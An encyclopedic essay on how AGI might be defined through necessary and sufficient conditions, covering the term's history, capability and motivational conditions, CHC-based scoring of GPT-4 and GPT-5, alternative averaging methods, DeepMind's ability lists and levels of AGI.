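# Sufficient Conditions for Artificial General Intelligence: Ability, Rational Action, Goals and Motivation

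## What it means to give sufficient conditions for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI, still hypothetical on many accounts, that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies say they aim to build it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both suggested in September 2026 that it had arrived, though according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition or a test. People who define AGI usually list conditions, such as that the system reasons, does at least as well as humans and has goals. What such a list can establish depends on whether the conditions are necessary, sufficient or both.

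A necessary condition for AGI is something a system must have to count as AGI. A sufficient condition is something that guarantees that a system with it counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses elephants as an example. If all elephants have trunks, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant, and being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. Occasionally a condition is both necessary and sufficient. By tradition, a person is a Cockney if and only if they were born within the sound of the Bow Bells in London.

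Most definitions need several conditions. A set of conditions that must all hold at once is a conjunction, and its members are jointly sufficient if together they guarantee the thing in question. For example, having four equal sides and four right angles is jointly sufficient for a shape to be a square. Neither condition is enough alone, because a shape with four equal sides may be a slanted rhombus and one with four right angles may be a long, thin rectangle.

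Suppose someone proposes that AGI is any system that can learn new skills and can match humans at most cognitive work. If they call the learning condition necessary, they are saying that nothing incapable of learning is AGI. They claim much more if they call the two conditions jointly sufficient, because then any system that meets both is AGI, whatever its design and whether or not anyone has built it yet. A single system that meets both and still isn't AGI would disprove that claim. More than one list of conditions may be sufficient. A thesis by Kyambadde names access to relevant input, appropriate function and self-sufficiency as sufficient conditions for general intelligence, and someone could consistently accept both that list and a quite different one.

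### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about how new technologies might destabilise relations between military powers. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious. The term spread through a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", and that he himself learned of Gubrud's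 paper only years later. The book came out in 2006 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. The editors had rejected "strong AI" partly because it implied that other people's systems were "weak", and partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

AGI was contrasted with "narrow AI", a phrase that Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Narrow AI covers programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "AGI" as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the chess system that beat Garry Kasparov, by some researchers who felt that their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was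 working in AI at the time, took the term as a pejorative aimed at everyone else's research, much of which later proved useful. The contrast with narrow AI was clear well before AGI itself was clearly defined. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the foundations of the field, treated the precise definition of AGI as one of the field's research questions.

### Five conditions

The contrast with narrow AI tells you that AGI must be broad. It doesn't tell you whether AGI needs aims of its own, and the early authors differed on this. Gubrud wanted something that could replace human brains in running a mine or planning a battle. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their book, wanted a program that also "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Put together what various authors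 have asked for and you get something like this:

1. The system reasons.
2. It performs at or above human level.
3. It acts rationally.
4. It forms goals.
5. It is motivated to pursue them.

The list combines conditions from several sources, so it would be unfair to attribute it to any one of them. Gubrud's definition contains the reasoning condition. The performance condition appears in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists that definition with several others. Rational action comes from decision theory and AI textbooks. In a reader comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner gives a compact version of the goal condition, that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in response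 to novel situations. Pennachin and Goertzel's mention of worries and feelings suggests the motivation condition.

Reasoning, human-level performance and rational action are capability conditions, which concern what a system can do. Forming goals and being motivated are motivational conditions, which concern what a system aims at, where its aims come from, or what moves it to act. Rational action is close to being a motivational condition, since an action is rational only relative to some goal. But the goal need not be the system's own, so a system that chooses good means to a goal its owner typed in would meet the condition.

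This split affects how the conditions can be tested. You can test for a capability by setting tasks and marking the results. But two systems could get identical marks while one follows an instruction and the other pursues a goal it chose itself, so a motivational condition seems to need evidence about the system's history or inner workings.

### What adding a condition does

Write C₁ for the set of all systems that meet condition 1, C₂ for those that meet condition 2, and so on. The systems that meet the first *n* conditions are the ones in every set at once, C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ. Add another condition and

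C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ ∩ Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

Adding a condition to the list either reduces the set of systems that qualify or leaves it unchanged. Each addition may therefore remove a false positive, a system that met the shorter list without being AGI, but it may also exclude a real AGI.

A sufficient condition for AGI can be correct even if some systems with general intelligence don't meet it. Pennachin and Goertzel consider the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in written conversation, sufficient but not necessary for AGI. A program without a human body can hardly be expected to talk convincingly about having the flu, and failing for that reason proves little. The conditions in a definition must each be necessary as well as jointly sufficient. Conditions that only need to be sufficient are easy to give. For example, "does everything any human has ever done, in a human body,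 with a human inner life" is presumably sufficient for general intelligence, but it doesn't help with any case that people actually argue about.

The table below applies the five conditions to five cases. The verdicts are rough and based on the assumption that the reference class (the humans and tasks used for comparison) is ordinary adults across most cognitive tasks.

| | Reasons | Human level or above | Acts rationally | Forms goals | Is motivated |
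|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | In arithmetic only | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | About chess only | In chess only | Within chess | No | No |
| Chatbot that only answers | Yes | Arguably | Hardly applies | No | No |
| Long-running software agent | Yes | Arguably | Mostly | Subgoals only | Disputed |
| Human child | Yes | No | Unevenly | Yes | Yes |

The calculator and the chess engine fail because they are narrow, and the term AGI was meant to exclude narrow systems. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

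The chatbot is a harder case. It does well on the capability conditions (rational action hardly applies to something that only answers) but fails the goal condition. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, would call it a mistake to exclude the chatbot for that reason. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, and argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Conner thinks this argument is much too hasty. If general intelligence does involve forming new goals, then the chatbot was a false positive and the goal condition correctly excludes it. Both sides could fill in the chatbot's row identically and still disagree about whether it belonged in the set in the first place.

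A child is not artificial and so could never be AGI, but is a good test of the "general intelligence" part. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who doubts that general intelligence exists at all, told Scientific American that young children are flexible, fast learners but not great long-term planners. So a child meets both motivational conditions more plainly than any machine in the table, but fails on performance. This is awkward because Chen and colleagues name humans as the paradigm of general intelligence. One could compare the child with other children, or give credit for the ability to learn instead of skills already learned, but either would change the condition. Nothing in the table satisfies all the conditions as they are currently listed.

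The child's row reflects a shortage of examples. Humans are the only general intelligence available for study, and humans reason, want things, have bodies and grow up. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) calls this working from a sample of one, and tests every candidate condition to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to have. The motivational conditions look the most vulnerable to this test. Every known generally intelligent creature is also motivated, but we would expect to see that whether motivation is essential to intelligence or just came along with it through evolution.

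A yes-or-no table also hides differences of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the work of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels of generality. Any graded condition needs a cut-off before it can go on the list. Raising that cut-off, like adding a condition, can exclude systems but never admit new ones.

### What AGI is and how to recognise it

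A condition can be the reason why its result holds, or only a reason for thinking that it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." Lambert's lively contributions may have made the seminar good. Or he may say little but have a knack for picking good seminars, in which case his presence is only evidence that this one was good.

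Criteria for AGI divide in the same way. A constitutive criterion specifies what AGI is, while an evidential criterion only gives good reason to believe that a system is AGI. One genuine exception refutes a constitutive criterion, but an evidential criterion can tolerate a few, just as a reliable medical test can give occasional false positives. A condition can also be necessary without being constitutive. Every AGI will presumably need a supply of energy, for example, but that isn't part of what AGI is.

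Chen and colleagues informally define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then infer intelligence as we do with other people, by accumulating evidence from behaviour without treating any single test as definitive. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, disputes both the definition and the inference. He objects to the definition because a look-up table could in principle give all the right outputs with no intelligence. He compares the inference to judging fruit in a grocery store, where a quick glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not once you know that people have spent years making convincing fakes. Similarly, he argues, the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a human and poor evidence in a machine built to produce it. This objection weakens the evidence but doesn't show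 that the machine lacks intelligence. Someone with independent reasons to trust the behaviour could accept the look-up table example and still keep the inference.

### Describing a concept or replacing it

Someone who lists conditions for AGI may be describing what people already mean by the term or proposing a more exact concept to replace it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the second activity explication, which means replacing a somewhat unclear concept with a clearer one for a stated purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the replacement to be exact, similar to the old concept in its intended uses, fruitful for further theorising and, other things being equal, simple. Similarity can be sacrificed for the other three, as when biologists went against ordinary usage and stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower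 concept served biology better. No replacement is the "correct" one, and several can coexist for different purposes.

The child is a serious counterexample if the five conditions describe what people mean by general intelligence, but if they are an explication for, say, labour policy, excluding children is at most a drawback to weigh. METR is open about choosing a definition: after surveying others, it settles on AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that take months. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also judges definitions by their usefulness, and rejects any that cover everything computable because no system could feasibly meet them. The failures of one-sentence definitions catalogued in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) might suggest that AGI has no set of defining conditions, but even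 someone who concludes this can still offer an explication.

Peter Strawson objected that this sort of replacement changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language. Strawson's worry has some force in the case of AGI. One of the definitions METR collects says that AGI is AI that generates $100 billion in profits. This definition is exact, simple and no doubt useful for enforcing a contract, but a company could reach that figure with a very good narrow product.

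### Two kinds of autonomy

Many definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, use the word "autonomous", which covers two properties. Operational autonomy means pursuing a goal without human intervention, whoever set the goal. Goal autonomy means setting or revising one's own final goals, which are goals pursued for their own sake. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, observes that engineers generally mean operational autonomy. A self-driving car has this kind of autonomy because it chooses its own course through traffic, though someone else decided that it should drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. Philosophers, following Kant, usually mean choosing one's own goal or principle. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the engineers' sense and measures autonomy by how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement.

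Either property can occur without the other. The car has only operational autonomy. A small child is closer to the reverse, since it has many projects of its own but needs help with most of them.

The software agent in the table shows why the distinction matters for the goal condition. Given a large programming job, it will break the work into subgoals, which it pursues because they help to reach another goal. Programs have long done this. Pennachin and Goertzel describe how the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, split a puzzle into smaller pieces until simple rules could handle them. If "forms goals" includes subgoals, the condition excludes very little, but if it means final goals, the agent fails it. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) groups formulating objectives, planning and persistence under "goal-directed autonomy", which makes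 it easy to miss that a system could plan and persist very well without ever choosing an objective.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an agent as autonomous if nobody retains the authority to revoke or override its goals, wherever those goals came from. This includes an agent whose owner permanently fixed its final goal when building it and then gave up all control. Such an agent is not autonomous by Totschnig's standard, because it can never choose or change its final goal.

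## Reasoning and other cognitive abilities as conditions

Reasoning, the first of the five conditions, means drawing conclusions from premises, evidence or examples. It includes deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and less certain kinds, such as generalising from past cases or finding the most likely explanation for something odd. Any general intelligence presumably needs reasoning, but it isn't enough. A program that proves theorems in one branch of logic may reason flawlessly and still be as narrow as a chess engine. Even someone who can reason about any subject needs premises. To diagnose a rash, for example, a doctor has to see it, know which diseases cause rashes like it and remember what the patient said. Gubrud's 1997 definition already required systems to acquire general knowledge as well as reason with it.

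People who do well on unfamiliar puzzles tend to do well on other mental tests too, so a reasoning test alone can be a good guide to a person's other abilities. AI systems don't reliably follow this pattern. On one set of tests, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 scored 80% for general knowledge and zero for reasoning about new problems. Its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 70% for reasoning and zero for storing new long-term memories. Because a reasoning test would have been a poor guide to either model's other abilities, several recent accounts of AGI list reasoning as only one of several abilities.

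### Ten abilities taken from psychology

Those scores come from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of its abilities and its skill at each. The definition leaves out physical skills and economic value.

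That definition doesn't specify which abilities to test, so the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory from psychology to choose them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers had mostly argued about general intelligence without using the psychological literature that already defined it.

CHC theory rests on factor analysis, in which researchers give many people a wide range of mental tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people with large vocabularies also tend to do well on general-knowledge quizzes, one underlying factor may account for both results. A century of such studies produced a three-level hierarchy of abilities. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list of digits. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as visual processing. The top level is a single general factor,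 *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others.

The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory abilities and build ten machine domains from the rest. They combine two of the remaining abilities into general knowledge and split long-term memory into two domains. Working memory is also a domain, so three of the ten concern memory.

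Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. The table gives one example task from each, with the points the authors awarded to the two models.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in Advanced Placement exams, which US school students take | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Score 4 out of 6 on essays from a graduate admissions test | 6 | 10 |
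| Mathematics | Solve over 90% of a set of algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete abstract patterns as well as the top 10% of people | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Notice repeats in a stream of images and a stream of sounds at once | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
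| Visual processing | Work out which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech as accurately as people do | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Report which way an arrow points as fast as an average well-educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In the reasoning domain, for example, deduction is worth 2 points, which a system can earn by matching human accuracy (86%) on a set of logic questions. Induction is worth 4 points and is tested with private versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which you find the missing piece of a pattern. The versions are private so that no company can train on them. A system attempts the puzzles once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions. Each time, it gets 2 points for reaching the 90th percentile of people, 1 point for reaching the 50th and nothing below that.

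Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, is worth another 2 points. In one question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Planning is worth 1 point. The last point is for adaptation, which is tested by card sorting. The system has to work out the sorting rule from being told only whether each choice was right, and the rule then changes without warning. GPT-5 got half marks for induction, nothing for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

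Passing a particular dataset doesn't always earn the points, because Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient for mastering a task. Companies sometimes train models on questions much like those in the tests, so they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write similar new ones. They also let other people grade models themselves and reach their own totals. In the terms of the previous section, the datasets are evidential criteria, and the ability to match an educated adult is the constitutive one.

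Some accounts report a score of 58% for GPT-5. This figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, which listed GPT-5's working memory score as 5 points in the summary table but 4 in the detailed table.

Both figures are now out of date as a guide to what AI can do. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published score on this scale for any model released in 2026. Some indirect evidence about adaptation comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a model must find out what to do. The paper relates its card-sorting test to this benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Adaptation therefore probably remained a weakness for some time after GPT-5, but newer models have since replaced both of those models too.

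### Why a total is not a conjunction

For Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% signifies AGI. A system can reach it only with full marks in all ten domains, so at that one point the total works as a conjunction. It doesn't work as one at any lower cut-off. Write s₁ to s₁₀ for the domain scores, each from 0 to 100. The total is their arithmetic mean:

A = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

If a score of 90% were considered close enough to AGI, a system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in the tenth would pass. "A Definition of AGI" gives the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. The paper recommends publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total. Even a cut-off of 95% would guarantee only half marks in the weakest domain, because all 5 missing points could come from that domain.

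A conjunctive condition sets a cut-off for each domain. If every cut-off is *t*, this is the same as requiring the minimum score to be at least *t*. The geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, lies between the minimum and the arithmetic mean. The table compares these three measures for some invented systems.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
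| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 10% | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| All ten domains at 80% | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the system with even scores last, while the minimum ranks it first by a wide margin. A score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, but a score of 10 lowers it much less, so the geometric mean isn't a conjunction either.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a whole family of means. The arithmetic mean, Fourati argues, assumes that excellence in one ability can make up for failure in another, whereas a complex system is often only as good as its weakest component. The generalised mean has an exponent *p* that controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses:

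Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, Mₚ is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the still stricter harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and approaches the minimum as *p* goes to negative infinity. Fourati's own measure averages Mₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
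| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, since it scores zero for memory storage. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which the formula needs for negative values of *p*. The published result corresponds to using one millionth of full marks. Using 1% would give a geometric mean of 39. Both numbers stand for the same score of zero, so it is hard to see what the 23-point difference could mean.

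The strict means also depend on how the domains are divided. If storage and retrieval are merged, as on McGrew's list, in the version where GPT-5 scores 57%, the merged domain gets 20%, the average of 0% and 40%. GPT-5's arithmetic mean over the resulting nine domains rises only to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 0% to 54% because no domain scores zero any longer. Splitting domains has the opposite effect. When Fourati applies geometric means to the parts of the reasoning domain, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% with the original weights and to 5% without them.

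In support of the new measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24 is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. GPT-4's score of 7 is close to the 6% it got on a different benchmark of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because benchmark percentages depend on how hard the questions are, and an easier pair of benchmarks could have matched the arithmetic means just as well.

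A harder problem for the strict means is that a blind person would score zero for visual processing. Their geometric mean and minimum would then both be zero, though nobody would deny that they have general intelligence. Fourati reasonably wants the measure to fail a system with no long-term memory, but no formula that treats all ten domains alike can fail that system and pass the blind person. In a simplified case, the two have the same ten scores in a different order, so any such formula, including the arithmetic mean, gives them the same result. Someone therefore has to decide first which abilities are necessary. Cut-offs can then apply to those abilities, while the others count towards a total or are left out.

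### Google DeepMind's list

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that included Shane Legg, give no total score in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which avoids the problem of averaging across abilities. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they identify ten abilities, but they draw on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought as well as psychological tests.

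Eight of their abilities are basic ones:

- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

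The differences from the CHC-based list could change the verdict on a system. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, and GPT-5 lost 7 points on it. Burnell and colleagues think speed is worth measuring but leave it out of their ten abilities, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. They also include mathematics in reasoning and problem solving instead of listing it separately. They do list metacognition separately, so a model that often misjudges whether its answers are right has a more visible weakness on their list.

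Evaluators would give a system a broad set of tasks for each ability, using questions kept private, and then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those adults the system beats at each ability. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and many of the tests don't exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced the framework, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

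Burnell and colleagues come close to treating the ten abilities as necessary conditions. They write that a system that lags behind people in any of them clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. But they don't claim that the ten are jointly sufficient. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample of people covers everything humans can do. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, count a system with full marks as AGI.

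Tools are another point of disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search for many of their tests and criticise "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness, as when developers feed a model a huge amount of text at once because it can't retain anything between sessions. This takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over weeks. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They admit that tools can spoil a test, since a system that looks up a historical date hasn't shown that it remembers one. A good workaround is enough if the condition is that a system can get a job done, but it hides a failure if the system must have a certain ability itself.

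Neither list includes a motivational condition. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning 1 point out of 100, and the tests supply the goal. For example, the system has to plan a trip to three cities, with a fixed number of days in each and a meeting with a friend.

DeepMind's list comes closer to including goals, because its executive functions include "goal setting and maintenance" to organise action. But this is an ability, and a software agent could show it by choosing subgoals for a job its user had assigned. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave out propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as its willingness to take risks and how well it fits human values. A system could therefore excel at all ten abilities without having a final goal of its own.

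### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people. Two skills belong to the same broad ability because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, which may be because humans share things such as similar brain designs. AI models have a different design and learn differently, so their abilities may not cluster in the same way. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but had no ability to store a new memory, which would be an extraordinary result for a person. A critic could conclude that the ten domains are a good way to divide up human differences but are arbitrary when applied to machine intelligence.

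Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They write that reasoning tests strongly predict people's other scores, but that the correlation needn't hold for AI. They therefore weight every domain equally, to signal that they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine, and treat the pattern puzzles as a test of abstract reasoning only. This addresses the worry that reasoning might count for too much, but the weighting still depends on how abilities are divided into domains, which is open to question. Memory has three domains and reasoning has one, so memory counts three times as much. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

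They could also have said that the theory describes the target rather than how machines work. If AGI means matching the versatility of an educated adult, a list of what such adults can do is the right place to start, regardless of how a machine's abilities cluster. It also helps that psychologists drew up the list for another purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sees an advantage in fixing the ten domains in advance, because nobody can then quietly narrow them after seeing where a system does well. It also stresses that adapting the tests, weighting them and deciding what counts as a pass are separate choices, which evaluators should disclose.

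This reply works better for the list of domains than for the tests. A short test of a person is informative because even narrow human abilities are correlated. Someone who can redraw a simple diagram two days after seeing it can probably also remember the layout of a friend's kitchen, whereas a model might be able to redraw the diagram and do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their examples don't exhaust the tasks and that evaluators should use the best tests available at the time. This is sensible, but it means that testing a machine for a human ability takes far more questions than testing a person for it.

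Factor analysis of many AI models may not be a better starting point, because a structure found among today's models might not fit the next design. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which various abilities improved together as the computing power used in training increased. This slightly resembles a general factor for machines, but it may show only that bigger models are better at most things.

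Burnell and colleagues expect some aspects of human cognition to prove irrelevant to machines, and note that some machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. This is hard to reconcile with treating every item on a list of human abilities as a necessary condition for AGI. Their detailed list includes forgetting, for example, because discarding outdated or irrelevant information makes storage and retrieval more efficient. A machine with plenty of storage could keep everything and label what was out of date, and it would be no less intelligent for lacking the ability to forget.

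## Performance compared with humans as a condition

Each ability on a list needs a pass mark, usually based on how well people do. "Performs at or above human level" can describe many different conditions, depending on which people and tasks make up the reference class and on the tools, time and cost allowed. Changing any of these can turn a pass into a fail.

### One system, several verdicts

Chess is a convenient example because players have numerical ratings. If player A, rated R_A, meets player B, rated R_B, the rating system predicts that A's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win, will be

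E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A hypothetical general-purpose AI model with a rating of 1,150 would be about as strong as a casual player. The table gives its expected score against four opponents. The ratings for the occasional player and the club player are illustrative.

| Opponent | Rating | Model's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult who doesn't know the rules | None | 100% |
| Adult who knows the rules but seldom plays | 800 | 88% |
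| Club player | 1,500 | 12% |
| Grandmaster | 2,500 | 0.04% |

The model is above human level at chess if the reference class is all adults, since the median adult rarely or never plays, but well below it if the class is club players. A grandmaster would lose about one point to the model in 2,400 games.

Tools can reverse the result. If the model may run Stockfish, a free chess program that no human can beat, it will beat the grandmaster, but so will anyone who runs Stockfish on a phone. Burnell and colleagues require that people and machines get the same tools, so both sides would have Stockfish, and the match would mostly compare Stockfish with itself. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that the choice of tools may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they might compare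 it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the realistic alternative.

Time and cost raise similar problems. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) would compare a machine with a human who uses the same energy and space. The reader likens ignoring these limits to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. This objection is fair if the question is how efficiently a system thinks, and employers would care about the cost of electricity. It is less clear why a correct proof should show less intelligence because finding it took more power.

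Burnell and colleagues chose adults with a secondary education as the comparison group because many real tasks need knowledge that people acquire by growing up and being taught. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge its written English against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. For chess, this standard excludes everyone who doesn't know the rules, but it's unclear whether it also excludes someone who learned them at eight and hasn't played since.

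The cut-off matters as much as the sample. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median in all ten of their abilities as matching at least half the sample, which understates its performance. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, about one in a thousand, would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but most people are probably below the median in at least one. By the standard Burnell and colleagues apply to machines, those people have "significant cognitive weaknesses". A cut-off at the 99th percentile in all ten might exclude everyone in the sample.

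An overall score also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system gets 95% on written questions and 30% on jobs that involve unfamiliar software, while people average 75% on both. If nine-tenths of the test consists of written questions, the system averages 88.5%, which is above the human average. With an even split it averages 62.5%, which is below it. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes from this sort of dependence that a language model's high scores are evidence of competence on a particular distribution of tasks and don't establish generality across all distributions. That seems right, but it applies to people too, since nobody is good at every possible task. Any comparison with humans therefore has to start from some range of tasks that someone cares about.

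### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and then proposed a scheme with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
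| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

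These ratings date from September 2023. A 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the old ratings, so the column of general examples does not show how the models of late 2026 would be rated.

Levels help show where definitions of AGI differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGI. Morris and colleagues equate that claim with Level 1. They think Level 2 best fits many earlier definitions, while OpenAI's is closer to Level 4. Two people who agree about every test result could therefore still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they require different levels.

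To reach a level as a general system, an AI must meet that level's threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They don't fix the percentage or the list of tasks. Testers would keep adding tasks until any remaining failures were too specialised or odd to matter in practice. They also write that you can show a system isn't AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. This is hard to reconcile with a required percentage below 100%, which should allow a few such failures.

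The name "Competent" also understates what Level 2 requires. On each task, Level 2 compares the system with people who have the relevant skill, and no one person has most skills. A system as good as the median translator, tax lawyer, statistician, and so on through most cognitive work would be unremarkable at each job but would have a far wider range of skills than any human.

Autonomy has a separate scale. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the levels above that, AI is a tool, then a consultant that contributes when asked, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work while a person gives feedback, and finally an agent that works alone. Better performance makes the higher levels feasible, but designers and users still choose among them. A car that drives itself everywhere would be a narrow system with a lot of autonomy, whereas people might use an AGI only as a consultant,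 either for safety or because they enjoy the work.

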